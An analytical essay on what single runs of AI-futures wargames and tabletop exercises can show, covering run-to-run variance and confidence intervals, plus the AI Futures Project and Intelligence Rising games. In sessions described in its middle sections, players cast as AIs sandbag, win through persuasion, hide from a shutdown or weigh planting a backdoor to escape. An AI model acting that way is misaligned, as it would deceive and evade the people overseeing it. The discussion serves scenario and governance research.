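# What One Run of a Strategic Role-Play Exercise Can Tell Us About AI Futures

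## Strategic role-play exercises and the arithmetic of a single run

A strategic role-play exercise is a structured session in which players take the parts of decision-makers, such as a president, a defence minister or the head of an AI company, and play out a scenario. The oldest form is the wargame, which dates to late eighteenth-century Prussia. Players in a wargame usually command opposing sides, while those in a tabletop exercise talk through an unfolding crisis. Organisers use the two names loosely. Since about 2017, researchers in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, have used such sessions to explore how competition over advanced AI might go. In some newer exercises, language models replace the human players.

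Many organisers hold an exercise once or a few times and draw lessons about arms races, treaties or accidents. The value of those lessons depends a good deal on what would have happened if the same players, or different ones, had played again.

The *design* of an exercise is everything the organisers fix before play: the scenario, the roles, the rules, the starting date and the method for deciding results. A *run* is one playing of a design from start to finish. An *ensemble* is several runs of a design, or of planned variants of it, analysed together. The wargaming analyst John Hanley makes a similar distinction in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), by Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, from a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts. He uses the example of baseball, which is a game, and the Yankees and Astros' match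 on 18 October 2017, which was one play of it.

### What happens in a session

NATO's wargaming handbook defines a wargame in terms of players' decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe an early AI exercise that combines these elements. They had by then tried it at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants.

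In one version, eight players fill fixed roles: the Chinese president and defence minister, the US president and secretary of defense, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Tencent and Alphabet. Each player gets a sheet describing their organisation and character. The game lasts four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiate, then commit to private and public actions, such as starting a research project, lobbying a government, poaching a rival's engineers or stealing a rival's code. The facilitator, who runs the session, then announces a "world update" and the next turn begins.

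The *adjudicator*, which may be a person, a panel, a rulebook or a language model, decides what each move achieves. In the looser version of the game, players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and the facilitator decided the results based on their own view of how the world works, sometimes with help from a random number generator. In the eight-player version, rules determine some of the results. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent", assigns it to projects, and rolls one die per unit of talent to see whether the research succeeds. Progress follows a technology tree, in which earlier inventions unlock later ones.

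The debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals whatever the players could not see, and the players assess how well their roles did and record any disagreement with the rulings.

In one run in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, confirmed reports of artificial general intelligence that sources rated anywhere from 25% to 75% safe, and Chinese preparations for a small city on Mars. The 17.1% is clearly not an estimate, and neither is a more sober-sounding result such as "general AI arrives by 2035 and nobody agrees whether it is safe", because both came from the same three players and one facilitator in a single afternoon.

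### Teaching, exploring, analysing

The number of runs organisers need depends on what they want from the exercise. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare, distinguish three uses. A teaching game makes a classroom idea such as deterrence vivid. An exploratory game gives officials and experts a problem to find out what they would want to know, what resources would matter and what questions deserve further research. An analytical game collects data to answer a specific question, such as whether a new weapon makes nuclear use more likely.

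The same session can serve several purposes, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* covers education, training, planning and executive decision-making. According to Goldblum and Reddie, problems arise when people confuse exploration with analysis. Most traditional defence wargaming is exploratory, yet designers and participants tend to believe that its results generalise. A single run can be enough for an exploratory game but usually not for an analytical one, because there is no other result to compare it with.

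Analysts have long known this. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) set out to build a crisis game at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. They wanted to be able to change key variables and "rerun" the game, which they listed as a requirement that traditional political-military games did not have to meet.

### Why two runs of the same design differ

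*Between-run variance* is how much outcomes differ when people replay the same design. It has several sources, and no one can tell from a single run how much each contributes.

Players are the obvious source of variation between runs. The *player composition* of a run covers the players' expertise, nationality and prior beliefs, and whether they know one another. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how RAND's mathematics and social science divisions produced the first political-military simulations, the "Cold War Games", in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. An official who saw only one of these games would have formed a firm impression of how a nuclear crisis goes, and that impression would have depended heavily on which game it was. Players can also differ in what they know, not just in ideology.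 Avin and colleagues found that many of their players had some idea of what a US president wants, but much less idea of what the head of an AI lab wants. Faced with a long menu of research options, some players picked at random.

Facilitators and adjudicators also add variation, and may well shape a game more than any player does. How much they shape it depends on the rules. Rubel (2006), then head of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, contrasts two methods in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. In a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules and tables determine movement, detection and combat, and play continues from whatever results they produce. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide the results of the players' plans, and may work backwards from a situation that the sponsor needs by a certain hour. Rubel concludes that a freely assessed game can expose relationships and flaws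 in plans, but cannot be used to find out who would win. Most AI exercises with a human facilitator lean towards free assessment.

Dice can also decide the outcome of a single run. Rubel describes a class at the college in which a small Red force destroyed a larger Blue fleet. Red scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, yet it rolled five hits in a row. The chance of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player protested. When a game is held only once, such a fluke is the whole result, whereas over a thousand runs, as Rubel points out, it would be a harmless outlier.

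Organisers also change the scenario between sessions by moving the starting year, adding a role or dropping an event. Strictly, that makes a new design, though a write-up may count every session as the same exercise. Goldblum and Reddie complain that even wargames held in series often change so much between sessions that nobody can compare them.

Early moves shape later ones. Avin and colleagues noticed that players reached agreements on AI safety more easily when cooperation began early in the game. A cooperative first turn, which may depend partly on who sat next to whom, can therefore affect the rest of the game. If each turn held only one either-or decision, a six-turn game would have 64 possible paths, and a single run would follow one of them.

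### Four things that people claim on the strength of a game

An *existence claim* is a claim that something can happen, and one run is enough to establish one. If players acting as a government seize an AI company, then at least one group of informed people found a way to do it under those rules. A run sometimes reveals facts as well. Rubel mentions a homeland-security game in which a state agency learned that it had to formally request federal disaster help and could not expect it to come automatically.

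A *frequency claim* is about how often something happens, for example that races usually end in an accident or that treaties rarely hold. The minimum evidence for such a claim is a count over several runs.

A *causal claim* is a claim that one feature of the game's design changes the outcome. Goldblum and Reddie give the example of testing whether hypersonic missiles make a nuclear first strike more likely. Researchers would run the game several times with the missiles in the players' arsenals and several times without, keeping everything else the same and assigning players to the two versions at random. Using their own game, SIGNAL, in which researchers can change each player's starting weapons, Goldblum and Reddie found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

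A *predictive claim* concerns the world outside the game. Its test is *predictive validity*, the rate at which an exercise's outcome matches what later happened. Hanley is more confident than most about predictive validity. He cites a US Navy study group that gamed an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in February 1990, months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and correctly anticipated what would drive the Soviet response. But he lists games that came close to later events without counting the games that did not, so his examples don't give a success rate. Peter Perla, another member of the working group, is more cautious, writing, "Games do not predict—people do." Players take an insight from the game, and whether it proves right depends on what they make of it.

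### What "valid" means

The working group settled on four conditions for a valid wargame: the sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design, the players follow that design, those who reconstruct and report the game do so honestly and completely, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The group called these conditions necessary but insufficient, and I think it was right. The first three concern good conduct, and the fourth depends on the sponsor's opinion. None requires the game to resemble the world, so a carefully and honestly run game about an impossible future could meet all four. Several members asked for such a resemblance in their own papers.

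The concepts Perla borrows from social science are more useful for judging what one run is evidence for. Internal validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers intend it to measure. External validity is how far a finding applies beyond the study, or, for an exercise, how far what happens in the room applies to the outside world. Perla adds reliability, roughly the tendency to give similar results when people repeat the procedure. In his view, a game whose runs diverge wildly is an unreliable predictor but may still draw attention to the factors that matter. Agreement between runs still needs explaining, because a quirk of the design could produce it.

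Goldblum and Reddie write that a one-off game represents, at best, "a" potential future and not "the most likely" one. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired the working group, lists being one-off or hard to repeat among the risk factors for what the group called malign games, which look valid but mislead the decision-maker.

### How much one run can tell

A confidence interval can make the phrase "a potential future" precise. Suppose an exercise design has a fixed chance p of ending in a certain outcome, such as a war over a chip factory, and a single run ends that way. The standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes any value of p that would produce a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. One run produces the outcome with probability p, so the method excludes only values below 2.5%. The 95% interval is therefore 2.5% to 100%, which rules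 out little except that the outcome is very rare under this design.

Estimates become more precise only slowly as runs are added. If all six of six runs end in war, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of war is 54% to 100%. If three of the six do, it is 12% to 88%. Estimating the probability of an outcome that happens about half the time to within ten percentage points takes roughly a hundred runs.

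A small number of runs can miss a possible outcome. If an outcome has probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 10% outcome, that chance is 90% with one run and 53% with six. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is based on 43 games, the largest number in the table.

| True chance of the outcome | Chance that 1 run misses it | Chance that 6 runs miss it | Chance that 43 runs miss it |
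|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 74% | 11% |
| 1% | 99% | 94% | 65% |

Most governments would want to know about a catastrophe that has a one-in-ten chance of happening. If each run of an exercise has that chance of producing it, six runs are more likely than not to pass without it. Organisers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

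A single run still provides some evidence, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that 60% of runs of an AI race game end in a serious accident under one hypothesis, and 20% under another. If someone plays the game once and an accident happens, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second triple, because an accident is three times as likely under the first. A reader who had thought the hypotheses equally likely should now put 75% on the first, and a reader who had given it 10% should move to 25%. If the run had ended without an accident, the odds would have halved, because that outcome has a probability of 40% under the first hypothesis and 80% under the second.

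That is a real shift from one afternoon's exercise, but the shift is much smaller when the hypotheses are close together. If one hypothesis gives an accident a 60% chance and the other gives it 50%, seeing an accident multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises a reader's confidence in the first hypothesis from 50% to about 55%.

The Bayes factor from a single run also shrinks when the hypotheses concern the world rather than the game, because the game may not track the world. Suppose the real AI race has either a 60% or a 20% chance of ending in an accident. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the game tracks the real race faithfully, and otherwise expects it to produce an accident 40% of the time whatever the truth. The probability of an accident in the game is then 50% under the first hypothesis and 30% under the second, so the factor falls from three to about 1.7.

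Causal claims require even more runs. If half of all runs escalate with or without a new rule, one run with the rule and one without it will still have different outcomes half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the escalation rate from 60% to 20%, at the conventional 5% significance level, researchers need about 22 runs of each version. If the drop is only from 60% to 50%, they need nearly 400 of each.

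### When thirty runs are worth eleven

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, but they seldom are. The same facilitator runs session after session, and the players come from the same few organisations and have read the same papers. Rubel saw this problem in a system that a large military organisation built to pool lessons from many games. The system gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. The same senior people were invited to game after game and made similar comments at each, so the system counted their repeated opinions as separate pieces of evidence.

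Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n runs fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between runs within a group (0 if they are no more alike than runs from different groups, 1 if they are identical), then the runs carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 30 runs, ten under each of three facilitators, with r at a modest 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and the 30 runs are worth about 11.

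Each additional session with the same three facilitators adds less information than the last. However many sessions they run, the effective number of independent sessions can't exceed the number of facilitators divided by r, which here is 15. A fourth facilitator raises that limit to 20. Organisers with time for only a few more sessions would therefore learn more by having new facilitators run them.

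### The error that repetition leaves alone

*Bias* is an error built into the design, the players or the adjudicator. The expected squared error of an estimated frequency equals the squared bias plus a variance term, which is the between-run variance divided by the number of independent runs. Repeating the same set-up therefore shrinks the variance term but does not remove the bias.

Suppose the true chance of a war is 30%, but an exercise produces war 60% of the time because its rules reward aggression. After ten runs, the estimate typically lies within about 15 points of 60%. After a thousand, it typically lies within about 1.5 points, but it is still about 30 points too high. The organisers then have a narrow interval around the wrong number, which is arguably worse than the acknowledged uncertainty they started with.

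Rubel describes several biases that replaying a game would not remove. Players are more aggressive than real commanders, since nobody dies and they don't have to live with the consequences. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small cell of experts played the US national command. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made fast, aggressive decisions, which let the operational players strike first and win by a wide margin. The organisers credited speed of command. Rubel objects that the national command in the game was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. A hundred more runs with the same pressure on the same kind of cell would have supported the same mistaken lesson.

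RAND has reviewed its own work more than once. In *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) attributed the differences between old games and later events partly to surprises in policy and technology. They also blamed too few choices and an unrealistic pace of building and scrapping forces. Those two faults were part of the design, so every run would repeat them.

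*Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compares games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states with how Russia's army actually fought. The games assumed that Moscow would prepare carefully. In Ukraine, the army had supply problems from very early on, and its troops were worse equipped and trained than the RAND team had expected. The comparison is loose because an attack on NATO is a different undertaking, and the RAND team warns against expecting Moscow to repeat its mistakes. But replaying the Baltic games with the same assumptions could not have exposed these weaknesses.

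AI exercises have their own bias. Avin and colleagues compress the arrival of transformative AI into a few game years, partly because the drama holds players' attention, and they acknowledge this at every debrief.

Changing the design of an exercise does expose bias. Hanley proposes that separate teams model the same contingency; if their results differ a lot, the findings depend on who built the model. In the 1960s US officials played a series of games about Vietnam, and according to an article in the defence analysis outlet War on the Rocks, the findings stayed remarkably consistent although the players, the context and the game design all changed. The first game already pointed to a long war of attrition. Agreement across different designs is much better evidence than the same number of replays of one design, though it can still mislead if all the designers shared an assumption.

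### Whether sampling statistics are the right test

Many practitioners would say that this arithmetic is irrelevant to an exploratory game, because they convene eight experts to find a move that nobody had thought of, not to estimate p.

*Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2025) describes a wargame as an immersive thought experiment whose product is the mental models that players build to make their decisions. An insight from the game is valid if the decisions faithfully reflect those models. Whether the decisions succeeded matters less, since success depends partly on luck. On this view, variance between runs is not a defect, because different players, or the same player on different days, bring different models to the game and should be expected to decide differently.

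Hanley adds that players argue at every move over options they then reject, so they explore many branches in a single run while playing out only one. Avin and colleagues count improbable endings among the main strengths of role-play. They advise that one action in ten should be something the player gives only a 10% chance of happening.

The argument goes back at least to 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated crisis games in drafts they circulated inside RAND. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recommends reading the whole exchange. Schelling compared a game to a picture with a hidden face. The artist put the face there and so cannot judge how hard it is to find, but can learn something by showing the picture to just one other person. Levine worried that the scenario people have just played comes to feel more probable than all the ones they did not play.

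The exploratory defence seems right for existence claims, and a new idea doesn't need a confidence interval, but the defence justifies less than its supporters suppose. A group looking for dangers can miss them. The table of missed outcomes applies to that group as much as to one counting dangers, so the absence of some disaster from one session is little reason to stop worrying about it. Hanley's unplayed branches help here if somebody writes them down. And if the product of a game is the players' mental models, as Ellison and Shepherd hold, then its findings are about those players. Exploration allows an organiser to report that a treaty *can* collapse over inspections, but reporting that treaties *tend* to do so is a frequency claim and requires more runs.

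## The AI Futures Project exercise: two sessions with opposite endings

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, is best known for *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years published in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they outperform humans at every task. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain races on and loses control of its AIs. In the other, it slows down and repairs them, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up in charge of them.

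The project also runs a tabletop exercise in which players take up this story partway through and decide what happens next. Several players have written about their sessions, and some, like the organisers, draw conclusions from a single session.

### How a session runs

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027. A US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their story that comes close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to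 intervene in a big way before then, but will consider extreme moves afterwards, when the players have real choices to make.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes an afternoon with a dozen people around a conference table. He sat opposite the people playing the US president and chief of staff, and the man on his left played the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project ran the session. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI abilities grew at the pace set in AI 2027.

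Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers, like Adler, believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably want what its makers intend. An AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended is *misaligned*. Adler's roll gave him a character that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity, though it was not evil. Other sessions use a similar draw, whose possible results include aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

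The draw adds to the variation between runs before anyone has made a decision. If the three kinds of goals were equally likely, two sessions with the same players and scenario would start with different kinds of AI two times out of three.

### A pause that worked and a pause that failed

One player took part in two sessions. The humans won the earlier one easily, and the AIs won the later one just as easily.

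The earlier session followed what the project calls "Plan A". In it, the US government was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the organisers expect a real administration to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the pause succeeded.

In the later session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and China failed to get a treaty.

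The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the US proposes a pause, its fallback is to win the race and accept some risk that AIs take over, so China will sign almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the "Plan A" session, China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer a US leader who doesn't care about the risk of a takeover.

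This is a good argument, but anyone could have made it without playing. It depends on America's lead in compute, the computing power that AI needs, and that lead is built into the scenario. AI 2027 gives China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026. China's weakness was therefore a starting assumption, and the two sessions illustrated how it might play out in negotiations. A person writing alone could easily leave out a detail like the one about Brazil.

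### What differed between the two sessions

The leader of the pause was only one of the things that changed, or may have changed, between the sessions, so their different endings don't show that a pause works if Washington leads it and fails if Beijing does.

| Feature | What the player reported | How it could have decided the ending |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Cautious and competent in "Plan A", ordinary in "Optimal China" | The country with the most compute wanted a pause in one session but not in the other |
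| Chinese government | Ordinary in "Plan A", cautious and competent in "Optimal China" | A China that refuses American dominance may be harder to strike a deal with |
| The AIs' goals | In "Optimal China", very power-seeking, with some ethical limits | An AI with benign goals might not have exploited the failed talks |
| Players | Names withheld under the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers' identities | A bolder or more persuasive negotiator might have got a treaty |
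| Rulings | In "Optimal China", persuasion by AIs worked very well, and missile strikes destroyed many data centres | A facilitator who doubted that AIs are so persuasive would have closed one of their main routes to power |
| Time available | About nine months to superintelligence at the start of "Optimal China" | An earlier start would have given China longer to negotiate |

Even the assigned dispositions changed for both governments, with one becoming more cautious and the other less so. This player saw two of the four combinations of cautious and ordinary governments. A session with two ordinary governments would show whether a cautious China helps at all.

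The AIs' goals also complicate the comparison. The AIs could win "Optimal China" only if the talks failed and the AIs wanted power. The American companies' safety tests missed that desire for power because they mostly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed anyway. If the AIs had drawn more benign goals, the same failed diplomacy might have ended well.

The contrast is still some evidence. Suppose one hypothesis gives humans an 80% chance of winning when the US leads the pause and a 20% chance when China does, and another gives them 50% either way. The observed pair of results has a probability of 64% under the first hypothesis and 25% under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of about 2.6. But the results can favour an explanation based on lucky dice rolls in one session and unlucky ones in the other by exactly the same factor. They support the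 idea that something in the table mattered, but they don't show which row.

To isolate the effect of who leads the pause, the organisers would have to fix the AIs' goals, keep the same facilitators, assign players at random and repeat both versions. Detecting a large effect would take 22 runs of each version, or 44 sessions. With a dozen players for four hours each, they would take more than 2,000 hours of people's time. A less time-consuming improvement would be to record whether the governments signed a treaty as well as who won, because the AIs' goals influence the treaty less than the final outcome.

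### Could China have played better?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, thought China could have played more boldly, especially by pressing for a deal early. He agreed that China's position was rough, and wanted to try again to see whether it could win.

If he is right, China lost partly because of how one person played it on one day. That may well be true, but an organiser can say the same after any defeat. The explanation would be more convincing if someone wrote down the bolder strategy in advance and several people then tried it. Even one win for China would show that its position isn't hopeless, while another defeat would leave the question open.

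Replaying the session would not change the time pressure, which comes from the scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027. If that rate continued, the nine months China had in the session would be about 14 months in reality. The extra months might matter a good deal to a government trying to negotiate a treaty, but every session that copies the scenario's pace leaves them out.

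It isn't even clear that a pause counts as a win. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player describes another session based on AI 2027, held in Washington, D.C., in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players unplugged all the servers internationally. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players did not play out what happened next, but they concluded that they had lost because they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

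### Misaligned AIs that declined to build successors

Sessions sometimes produce events that nobody planned. One of the organisers recalled a session in which all the AIs were misaligned but refused to start an intelligence explosion, the rapid cycle in which AIs build ever smarter AIs. They faced an alignment problem of their own, because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences.

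That session shows that a person playing a misaligned AI can reach this decision for an intelligible reason. It does not show that a real AI would, because the players were human and had probably spent years thinking about why building a superintelligence is dangerous. Whether the idea carries over to real AIs depends on the reasoning, and readers who discussed the session online found several weak points in it. An AI might expect a rival company's AI to press ahead anyway, which is the same logic that keeps human companies racing. Training might favour AIs that believe their control methods are good enough, since such AIs are more productive researchers. And an AI only slightly smarter than humans might work out how to control its successor, in which case it would have no reason to hold back.

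Players have described AIs refusing to work in other sessions too, for different reasons. In one, an aligned American AI kept *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. This horrified the players on its own side, who thought it was misaligned. It later explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition. In another, the AI would sabotage China's progress but would not improve its own side's systems until people it trusted were in power. These refusals make it more likely that the next session will include one, but they are weaker evidence about real AIs, because a human playing an AI brings human ideas about loyalty and legitimate authority to the role.

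### "None of this happened in our wargames"

The opposite inference starts from something that doesn't happen in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. A committee cuts off a misaligned AI called Agent-4 from the shared memory its copies rely on, and Agent-4 doesn't manage to stop it. A reader asked why a system that runs the company's cybersecurity would do nothing. It could have planted a backdoor to escape, or let a competitor steal its weights and passed this off as an ordinary theft. It could also have leaked embarrassing facts about the people who wanted to slow down.

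One of the scenario's authors answered that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, though he conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. He also doubted that all of these moves were low-risk for Agent-4, and he called the objection the best the team had received. He treated the wargames as only one consideration among several, but how much evidence do they provide?

If 25 independent sessions contained no backdoor, we could rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a chance of a backdoor above about 11% per session. But only sessions in which an AI knew it was about to lose its access count. If there were only five of those, the limit would rise to 45%.

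The outcome also depends on the player's skill. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. Even if a real AI in Agent-4's position would certainly plant a backdoor, a human in the role might think of it only one time in ten. In that case, five relevant sessions would pass without a backdoor 59% of the time. Players might also not mention an unused backdoor in the debrief.

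The person playing the AI is less capable than a superintelligence would be, so a win in that role is more informative than a loss. A superintelligence could presumably find any winning strategy that a person finds within realistic rules, and it might succeed even where the person fails. The realism of the rules matters here because the AIs in "Optimal China" gained much of their power through persuasion, and the player who described the session was not sure that real AIs will be so persuasive.

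Events that happen in every session need the same careful interpretation. The project reports that there are "always cyberattacks" in its exercise. If that means 30 sessions out of 30, the chance of a cyberattack in a session is very likely above 90%. But each session opens just after China has stolen the American company's model, so the players begin in the middle of a cyber conflict.

### From about 25 exercises to one story

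The front page of AI 2027 credits approximately 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. The project's *About Us* page credits "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, and elsewhere mentions over 30 iterations. These figures can all be true, since "more than a dozen" is loose and the larger total may include later sessions. The exercises were not necessarily repeated runs of one design. "Plan A" and "Optimal China" had different premises, and other groups make their own versions. The *AGI Animals wargame* post recounts that Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animal welfare, ran the exercise once unchanged and later adapted it into a three-hour game about the future of the animal movement.

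The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again, without compiling statistics from the sessions. The "race" ending came first, and the team added the "slowdown" branch because they wanted a more hopeful ending that began from roughly the same premises. The key events fall in 2027 because of Kokotajlo's own estimate of when AI would match humans, and the compute figures came from a separate forecast. The exercises probably had the most influence on the scenario's account of what governments and companies do after April 2027, when trends become a poor guide.

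The project says that most sessions end with superintelligence, the AI is sometimes misaligned, Taiwan "sometimes" gets invaded, and "in a few cases" there is a third world war. It gives no counts, so readers can't work out how often each outcome occurs. If three of 30 sessions had a world war, for example, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%, and even that rate would describe only the exercise.

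The exercise also risks circularity. Earlier sessions informed the AI 2027 scenario, which now sets the opening and pace of the sessions. A player who comes away finding AI 2027 plausible has spent four hours working within its assumptions. Later sessions can explore what follows from those assumptions, but they can't confirm them.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a way to use a single story without knowing how often its events would happen. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The authors think many proposals fail this test.

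Retraining programmes, which governments used in response to earlier waves of automation, start to look weak as a response to AI when someone writes a scenario in which AI can do all knowledge work. Office workers move into manual jobs or jobs where people want a human, and the writer has to decide how many such jobs there are and how soon automated researchers will solve robotics. "Beat China" also looks weaker once the writer has to decide what the winner does with a one-year lead.

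The authors' best example is a mistake they made while writing a story in which the US and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they recommend governments do now.

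One story was enough for that, because a single clear case can show that a plan has a gap. A story in which the plan works is much weaker evidence, and the authors treat it only as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder has to submit with a bid.

A policy can also fail in a scenario because of the scenario's assumptions. The authors argue that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in a scenario where OpenBrain must choose between a possibly misaligned AI and losing to China. But they accept that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which liability might work. They hope written scenarios will shift the debate to which future is more plausible, though a scenario cannot settle that question.

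The tabletop exercise helps most with one of the authors' tests, which asks whether the world of a scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. A lone writer can easily forget that a country bound by a treaty will look for ways out of it. The person playing that country in a session has every reason to look, which the authors cite as one reason the exercise is useful.

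Readers of the proposal objected that real leaders often don't follow their incentives, and one pointed to American tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that equilibrium was meant only as a sanity check. Needing a major government to act against its interests counts against a plan, but the plan may still be acceptable if there is a good argument that the government will do so. Another reader complained that scenarios rest on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause, verify or enforce anything.

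The authors warn that writing a detailed story can make the writer too confident in it. Psychologists call the tendency behind this, to rate easily imagined events as more likely, the *simulation heuristic*. A four-hour session in which the player personally signs the treaty or loses the war could well have a stronger effect than writing.

The AI Futures Project published its own large application of the method, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that six authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments.

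Readers began debating Plan A at once. One objected that controls on giant data centres would not stop researchers from publishing an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Others pointed out that the plan does try to slow algorithm research, and one asked how a deal would hold if both governments could secretly run such an algorithm. One author conceded that "Plan S", a much longer halt that the document also sketches, might be better than Plan A.

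The earlier "Plan A" session could not have tested the hardest part of this proposal, because it began with a US government that already had the necessary caution and competence. Separately, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely a real government is to adopt the plan by the time he discussed the plan on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

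## Intelligence Rising: 43 games recalled by three facilitators

The AI Futures Project gives no counts from its sessions. There is a fuller record of Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the eight-player game that Avin and colleagues described in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have written up 43 games of it, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the paper's four authors helped design the game, and between them they ran all 43 sessions. They saw what happened first-hand, but they are also judging their own work.

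The game began in July 2017, when Avin played through a possible AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The session did not end well, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin is a researcher. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran free-form versions for the next two years. In 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day design sprint and wrote the first version with fixed teams and rules. The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in-person play resumed in 2022.

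### Four teams and a handful of dice

Two of the four teams are the governments of the US and China. The other two are companies, one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour, and a game has four to six turns.

The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, divide each turn into two parts. Each team takes two policy actions of its own invention, at least one of them public, and assigns all its AI researchers to projects, which it can also keep secret. No team learns what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves everything at once.

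Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (persuasion and law-making), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and budget. These scores affect how the team's policy actions turn out. To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls six-sided dice and counts each five or six as a success.

Teams work their way up a technology tree with two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. At the fourth and last level, a team can build what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, AI products bring "concerns", which are harms that players can spend actions to limit.

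A team wins if it builds the most advanced AI safely, or if one of its four scores stays three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if somebody builds the most advanced AI without enough safety work, or if global stability, a shared score that starts at seven out of ten, falls to zero. A dice roll decides whether the finished AI is safe. Dice also decide the US presidential election every second turn, after the facilitator considers factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

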